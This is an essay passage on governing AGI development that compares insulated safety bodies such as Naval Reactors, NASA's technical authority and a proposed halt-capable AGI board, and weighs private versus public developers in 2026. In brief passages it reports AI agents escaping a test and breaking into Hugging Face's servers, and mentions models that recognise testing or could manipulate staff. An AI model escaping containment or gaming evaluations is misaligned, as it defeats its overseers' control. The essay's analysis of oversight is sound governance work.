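Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the US naval nuclear propulsion programme in the late 1940s and ran it for more than thirty years. On February 1, 1982, as Rickover was leaving, President Reagan signed an order to preserve what he had built. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) gives the director an eight-year term. The director works for both the Navy and the Energy Department, and the two secretaries can end or extend the term only if they agree. Under *50 USC 2406*, the director has direct access to the energy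 secretary, and the order stays in force until Congress changes it, so a new president cannot revoke it on the first day in office the way Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

Any eight-year term spans two presidential inaugurations. Admiral William Houston, who took over in January 2024, will have worked under at least three presidents if he serves his full term. Four of the six directors who have left since 1982 served about eight years, including Houston's predecessor, Admiral Caldwell. One of the others left after about three years to become the Navy's top officer.

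Long terms also mean fewer appointments to fight over. Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors* describes how Houston waited about six months for confirmation while Senator Tommy Tuberville blocked military promotions over an unrelated abortion-travel policy. With eight-year terms, such a delay can happen about once a decade, whereas CAISI had several leaders in 2026 alone.

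The director of Naval Reactors has less legal protection than the rule suggests. A president who wanted to remove the director could tell both secretaries to agree, and after *Slaughter* would probably not need their agreement. No president has publicly tried, so there is little evidence of whether the rule would hold. Naval Reactors also has no special funding. Its director had to defend his yearly request to a Senate subcommittee in April, as other programme heads do (Houston 2026, *Statement of Admiral William Houston*).

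The naval reactor programme's safety record probably owes more to its sponsors' need for safe reactors than to legal or funding protections. The navy needs submarines that return from sea, foreign ports will not admit ships with leaking reactors, and one bad accident could end nuclear propulsion. The programme is also responsible for its reactors from design to disposal, so managers cannot leave a problem to another organisation. Sponsors' needs would protect safety less at an AGI developer, because a model can succeed commercially and please its sponsors for years before anyone discovers what is wrong with it.

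### Engineers who own the rules

The space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had knocked a hole in its wing during launch. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights. The design rules allowed no such debris, but managers had come to treat it as a repair issue. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, and managers refused.

After the Challenger accident, the Rogers Commission recommended that NASA set up a headquarters safety office with "direct authority" over safety. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA set up the office but never gave it that authority. Each space centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. Meanwhile, the Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA contracted out some safety oversight to save money.

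The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the underlying mistake was letting the same managers control the schedule, the budget and the safety rules. By its count, the Shuttle had 4,222 parts in the most critical categories, whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had waived its requirements for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the standards and any waivers, decide what counted as an anomaly, and separately confirm that a Shuttle was ready to fly. Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

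The Navy was one of the board's models. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that certifies the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. Managers of submarine programmes cannot waive its requirements on their own. The only submarine the Navy has lost since then, Scorpion in 1968, was not certified. The board also admired how Naval Reactors handled disagreement. Leaders there ask for minority opinions, and if nobody objects, they are expected to look for objections themselves. Naval Reactors had also trained more than 5,000 people on the lessons of NASA's Challenger accident.

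NASA first gave technical authority to its chief engineer, who issued warrants to individual experts to control particular standards. By 2006 it had replaced the warrants with a system that runs through the space centres. Engineers with technical authority are still paid from outside the programmes they check and can take disputes to the administrator. But they belong to centres whose directors want programmes to succeed and bring in work, which is closer to the old arrangement than the Columbia board wanted.

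The new system faced an early test in July 2006, when NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching a Shuttle until engineers had dealt with more of the foam. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if the Shuttle was damaged, and he worried that a delay would leave less time for later flights. That flight and the 20 that followed before the Shuttle retired in 2011 all returned safely.

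Whether the authority succeeded depends on its purpose. It did not stop the launch, and schedule was one of the administrator's reasons for going ahead. But the administrator knew who objected and why, which nobody above Marshall knew the night before the Challenger launch, and the objectors kept their jobs.

At an AGI developer, a technical authority could control the threshold for releasing a model. In the earlier example of a limit that slipped from 5% to 8%, the release team would have had to ask engineers outside its management for each waiver, and those engineers would have known about the first when they considered the second. The authority would also need its own chips, because otherwise the people it was checking could limit its testing. Evaluators have no agreed standard for a safe model, so much of the authority's early work would be writing one.

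### A board that can stop a training run

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies several of these ideas to an AGI programme under direct US government control. Congress would create a civilian-led board of experts on catastrophic AI risk, with binding authority over the largest training runs and the project's use of its own models. The project would need approval from a supermajority of the board before training a model, refining it, using it internally, or giving it more access or computing power. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe.

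This puts the burden of proof on showing that a system is safe, as Thiokol's engineers thought was the rule until the night before the Challenger launch. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary.

Stopping a training run would be much easier than starting one. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it could manipulate people. The person who asked for the halt might have to justify it within an hour, and longer pauses would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. If staff could not settle the concern, the board would decide whether to resume.

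Spies or disgruntled employees could abuse this, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, but the short first halt limits the damage. If 1,000 staff each stopped a run by mistake once every five years, there would be 200 false alarms a year. At an hour each, they would take up about 2% of the year's training time. Longer halts would lose more time, and staff might start ignoring the alarm.

The plan also includes a dissent channel in which a surrogate can speak for an anonymous employee, auditors who check whether the safety methods work, and a separate team that only estimates risk. It suggests giving the auditing role to a special inspector general. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law required. A judge later found the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

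Hastings-Woodhouse wrote before *Slaughter*. The proposed AGI board is modeled partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which relied on the kind of tenure protection that the Court has now undermined. A president could probably fire members of the AGI board for votes he or she disliked. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also can only make recommendations to the Energy Department, which may reject them.

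Voting rules could make firing board members less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum and supermajority requirements among the tools Congress still has. On a five-seat board, two members might oppose a training run. If the law requires approval by "four-fifths of members in office", the president can fire both opponents and the other three can approve the run immediately. If it requires four votes regardless of vacancies, the three remaining members cannot approve anything until the Senate confirms a fourth. The president could make a temporary appointment during a Senate recess, though senators can usually prevent that by not recessing.

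What happens when a board cannot vote matters as much as how many votes it needs. When the Tennessee Valley Authority's board lost its quorum, the plants kept running and new decisions had to wait. At an AGI developer, the law would have to bar training without a board vote. Otherwise, the president could disable the board by leaving its seats empty.

A president could still order the run and ignore the board. Few people could show a court that a secret training run had already harmed them, so a lawsuit would be difficult. Congress could forbid the developer to spend any money on a run that the board had not approved. Officials who knowingly break such a ban can in theory face prosecution. Congress used a spending ban to stop NASA from ending Constellation, and NASA obeyed it for months at considerable cost. A president might argue that Congress cannot restrict the commander in chief in this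 way, particularly if the programme was military.

### What insulation costs

Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". If an independent board approved a model that then caused a disaster, the president could blame the board, the board could blame the technical team, and voters would have nobody to remove. Roberts also argued that agencies outside the president's control often end up serving Congress. An independent AGI agency could end up serving the members whose states have the data centres.

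The accountability argument is strong for decisions about what AGI is for, which is why Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety. It is weaker for decisions about whether a test is valid. But technical and political decisions overlap, because how much risk to accept depends on how dangerous it would be to fall behind a rival, which is a political judgement.

Insiders can also capture an insulated body. Few people understand both frontier models and catastrophic risk, and many of them have worked for AI companies or for each other. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic AI safety concepts, so a president cannot simply appoint distinguished computer scientists. Even a board with no obvious conflict of interest may defer to the people it oversees. WPLN News reported that the TVA's directors had not challenged the agency's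 major decisions in recent years and had repeatedly handed power to the chief executive.

Insulating safety work from politics protects bad plans as well as good ones. If Congress had written the best tests of 2023 into law, evaluators might still be running them on models that can recognise when they are being tested. A director who was sure that alignment was easy and served eight years could do more damage than a political appointee who left after two. Naval Reactors avoided this problem partly because the physics of reactors does not change from one director to the next.

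Congress can reduce the downsides of political insulation by being selective about what it protects. If it protects only the people who can stop a training run, a mistake is more likely to end in delay. Protecting the whole developer also shields managers who want to go too fast, and a later president who wanted to slow down would have trouble replacing them. The Tennessee Valley Authority's independence, for example, protected its management of coal ash ponds as well as its engineers. A board that could only stop work could still do harm by holding back a system that would have saved lives or by letting a less careful rival get ahead.

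| Threat | Arrangements that help most | How they can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Election timing | A release decision by people whose terms outlast the president's | The president replaces them |
| Late or smaller budgets | Advance appropriations, a reserved share, a levy on existing sales | Congress cancels the money, or managers relabel other work as safety |
| Sponsors' deadlines | A technical authority with its own money and chips, staff power to halt a run, a required safety case | The developer's head overrules the objection, or the board defers to the developer |
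| Change of administration | A statute, a long fixed term, a spending ban, votes counted by seats, an auditor in Congress's branch | New leaders redirect the staff, or a new Congress changes the law |

Redirection is the hardest of these to prevent, because a new director could respect the 8% share and still move every alignment researcher to short-term testing. Congress could require that, say, half of the reserve go to projects lasting at least three years, and have GAO check each year what the researchers were working on. An administration could still choose poor projects, but its choices would be on the record, and a committee could ask about them before the researchers had left.

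## Would a private developer have a longer horizon?

Elections and budget fights count against a public AGI developer only if the alternative would plan further ahead. The obvious alternative is today's arrangement, where investors pay for the research and companies compete to sell the results. A better way to compare the two than past accident rates is to ask how far ahead the people who control the money have reason to look, and what they lose by waiting. Accident rates would not settle the comparison because NASA, power companies and AI laboratories do such different work.

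### Why a shareholder might care about year eight

Suppose a $100 million alignment project would prevent a $1 billion loss eight years from now. A president who faces the voters in year four gains nothing from it, but a shareholder gains even if they plan to sell next year, because buyers will pay more for a company that isn't heading for a $1 billion loss. At a discount rate of 10% a year, avoiding the loss is worth about $467 million today. Politicians have no equivalent of a share price that would let them profit now from a benefit that arrives under their successors.

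The argument assumes that the company would bear the loss itself. If an escaped model cost the public $1 billion and the company paid only $100 million of it, the project would be worth $47 million to shareholders. A board that cared only about profit would reject the project, however far ahead the board looked. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from short-termism.

Investors also have to be able to see the project. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989), Jeremy Stein modelled investors who judge a company partly by its current earnings, which managers can raise by cutting spending that outsiders cannot observe. Because investors expect these cuts, a manager who refused to make them would make the company look worse than it was. Every manager therefore cuts, even though investors aren't fooled. This is close to Rogoff's model of election budgets, with a share price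 in place of a vote, and alignment research is vulnerable to cuts in both cases.

### Do listed companies neglect the long term?

Many corporate managers admit they would put short-term earnings ahead of longer-term spending. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). About 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. About 55% said they would delay a new project to meet one, even if the company lost a little value. The questions were hypothetical, but the executives had little reason to make themselves look worse.

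Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017) compared US workplace injury records with analysts' profit forecasts. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that just met or narrowly beat their forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them easily. The first group had also increased workloads and cut discretionary spending. The pattern was weaker among companies that did more business with the government. This is a correlation, since companies don't narrowly meet their forecasts at random, but of these studies it comes closest to addressing whether financial targets weaken safety.

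Researchers disagree about whether listed or unlisted companies invest more overall. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, matched listed American companies with unlisted ones of similar size in the same industry. The unlisted companies invested about 7% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 4%. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (2021), by Naomi Feldman and colleagues, used corporate tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than comparable unlisted ones, especially in research and development. Companies also shifted their investment towards research after going public and away from it after going private. I would give the tax study more weight here, because it counts research directly and alignment work is research.

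Going public may still change what kind of research a company does. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that completed a share sale with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Because companies that withdraw might be weaker to begin with, Bernstein used stock market movements just after each filing, which affect whether a company completes the sale but are unrelated to its research. Going public left the number of patents about the same but cut later citations of them, a rough measure of originality, by around 40%. Many of the best inventors left, but the listed companies hired new ones and bought other firms' inventions, so the overall loss was smaller than the citations suggest.

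Cancer research offers a better parallel for prevention. A drug company usually files its patent before it starts clinical trials, so a long trial uses up years of protected sales. Trials of drugs for advanced cancer are short, because researchers soon learn whether patients live longer, but trials of drugs that prevent cancer are very long. Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams found in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015) that private companies ran far fewer of the long trials. US regulators had approved six products for preventing cancer, and all depended on either publicly funded trials or an early marker that stood in for survival. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research.

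Some of that gap comes from patent law rather than impatient investors. Either way, public money paid for work that companies had reason to avoid, which is a point in favour of a public developer. It also suggests that a private developer would do more alignment research if someone found an early, trustworthy sign that the research was working.

The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism is a serious problem. In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he argued that critics had been making the charge for decades, and that if they were right, profits should have fallen by then. Instead, profits were close to record levels. This is a good reply to the claim that companies underinvest in future products, but a much weaker one to the claim that they neglect safety, because profits leave out most of the harm a company does to other people.

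### Commercial pressure in 2026

Investors are willing to wait for AI profits. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). That is about 26 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. It raised $81.3 billion from the IPO and another $26 billion privately (NPR, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*). Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) calculated from the company's registration papers that it had $131 billion on hand before the IPO.

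Anthropic has about $238 billion, enough to pay for the $800 million safety programme in the earlier budget example for almost 300 years, and no stopgap budget can delay that money. But it has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026). Its cash covers roughly a quarter of this, and the rest equals more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company therefore has to keep growing quickly, and it grows by releasing new models.

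Anthropic's shareholders have limited power to demand faster growth. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' returns against a stated public purpose, in this case developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz points out that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Anthropic should therefore be better protected from impatient investors than most listed companies are, although much depends on the founders' judgement.

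Competition probably matters more than shareholders do. In February 2026, nine months before the share sale, Anthropic dropped its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. It would now slow down only alongside its rivals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. According to Forkast, experts who graded AI companies' safety work found that leading firms had weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. No company scored above C- for its controls on catastrophic risks, and Anthropic, which came first overall, got a D+.

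A company might pause a release if its rivals did too, but not alone. Suppose holding back a model for three months costs the company $1.2 billion in sales and saves it $2 billion in expected losses from an accident. The pause is worth it if rivals also hold back. If they don't, the company also permanently loses customers worth $2 billion, and the pause costs $1.2 billion more than it saves. Even a company that plans eight years ahead could therefore release the model.

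A conditional promise is worth something only if the condition can be met. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from techtrenches.dev, argues that it never will be, because one laboratory will always refuse. The article notes that Anthropic was valued at $183 billion while the pledge was in force and $380 billion after it was gone, but admits that the timing can't prove a motive.

Amodei answers such critics by listing choices that cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering out help with biological weapons, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and supporting a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Most are also one-off decisions that outsiders can see, so they are weak evidence of whether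 less visible research gets its share of chips.

OpenAI's dispute with its own staff is harder to judge because the company has not given details. In October it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, a good example of work whose benefits come later. The researchers also said the way the company talked about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could be true even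 if OpenAI's account is accurate.

The best outside view of a private developer's safety work comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In an August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed on balance, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but did not remove anything.

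A model that is safe only because its abilities are limited can become unsafe as it improves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again judged catastrophic risk to be low for models as of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A later METR study, covered in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), found that Anthropic is now developing its systems about twice as fast as last year. Amodei compares the company to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but chooses 90. A long horizon matters most in this situation, because the research needed for the next few generations of models has to start before those models exist.

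### Politics reaches private companies too

Private ownership does not prevent political interference. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove some of its models' guardrails. When the company refused, the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

On June 12 the Commerce Department went further and used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) treats these events as licensing in practice, although the president's June order on testing disclaims any licence requirement.

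The two episodes pushed in different directions. The Pentagon punished a company for keeping a safety measure, and the Commerce Department kept powerful models off the market for almost three weeks. A company that cannot predict which it will face next has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration, which might mean dropping research the administration dislikes.

The government still had less control over Anthropic than it would have over a developer it owned. The Commerce Department could use export controls to block a product, but not to replace Anthropic's research chief or move its alignment team to other work. It did not need Congress to agree, however, so it could act about as quickly as a government can fire a public developer's director. A private developer is therefore exposed to sudden political decisions about its products and fairly safe from the slower interference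 that ends a five-year project in its third year.

### Should investors or the public own it?

Schneier and Sanders think that commercial incentives are the deeper problem. The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI, but Schneier and Sanders think both laboratories gave in to the same market forces. They also argue that a frontier model is expensive to train and loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its owner has little time to earn the money back. Under democratic control, they argue, a laboratory could weigh the costs and benefits of each training run instead of trying to match a rival's.

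A government developer could take its time if it were the only developer, or if the others slowed down too. If Google carried on while two nationalised laboratories moved slowly, Congress would soon ask why the public laboratories had fallen behind. The Shuttle's history also gives little reason to think that congressional oversight alone makes an agency patient.

Adam Thierer argues against any form of government ownership, including share stakes, which he calls "soft" nationalisation, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that people discover through competition which ideas and products work, whereas officials running a nationalised industry would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with AI's risks through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

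Thierer is mainly worried about innovation, but his point extends to safety research. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will succeed. If five companies each pursue a different one, a bad choice by one research director wastes a fifth of the effort, while a bad choice by the single director of a public monopoly could waste all of it. But the competition that produces this variety also makes pausing harder.

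Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more listed companies build AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Rival powers could then gain from the project's success and would have a little less reason to race against it. The host government could still block unsafe products, or stop development until the company met its standards, but it would promise not to seize the company or tax it punitively. Bostrom thinks long-established property rights may hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI.

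Property rights affect horizons as well as fairness. In the example of the $100 million project, investors who expected a 10% chance each year that the government would take the company without compensation would value the year-eight benefit at about $201 million instead of $467 million. The company would invest only if it expected to bear at least half of the loss, up from about a fifth. Even talk of nationalisation could therefore make a private developer more short-sighted.

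Bostrom's model has two problems here. First, a government's promise not to expropriate is open to the same doubt as a president's promise to hold back a risky model, since a later government may have strong reasons to break it. Bostrom himself expects an enormously profitable AGI company to be a tempting target. Second, he concedes that if several companies compete, one that refuses to build a harmful product may just leave the sale to another. A single company would avoid this problem and face much less pressure to hurry, but a government that depended on that company might find it very hard to say no. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company or several would be better.

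### When does public scrutiny make a developer more patient?

Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979, American electricity companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced operators to inspect other companies' plants. Its ratings affect what a plant pays for insurance. The companies accepted this because another accident anywhere could have shut down all their plants. The discipline seems to have survived stronger commercial incentives. About half of American reactors later passed from price-regulated utilities to companies selling power in competitive markets, and Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety did not get worse at those reactors and improved on some measures.

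Boeing's experience was less encouraging. Crashes of its 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and US regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. Regulators then capped production at 38 of the aircraft a month until Boeing's quality improved. Public outrage and a long grounding had not been enough to fix the factory's quality problems, but the cap at least removed the reward for working faster.

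These cases suggest that an accident lengthens a private company's horizon when someone outside the company can make rushing unprofitable, or when competitors will suffer for one another's mistakes. AI companies face these pressures only in part. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. But Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Investigators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them, so even a justified dismissal could make the next investigation harder.

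Anthropic has given inspectors more access. In October it gave six METR staff company computers, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Competition therefore limits what the public can learn, even from a company that has invited inspectors in.

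Going public also brings some scrutiny. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic had to publish its finances and warn investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. But these rules protect investors, and a company can satisfy them without disclosing how many chips its alignment team has.

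A public developer would answer to Congress, auditors and the press, and so face more oversight than any company, unless the government classified the work. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and that Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt died. Regulators also tend to go easier on other parts of government. David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), and found that the public ones broke US clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to be penalized for it. An agency that could make Boeing slow down might have much less success with a laboratory that reported to the same president.
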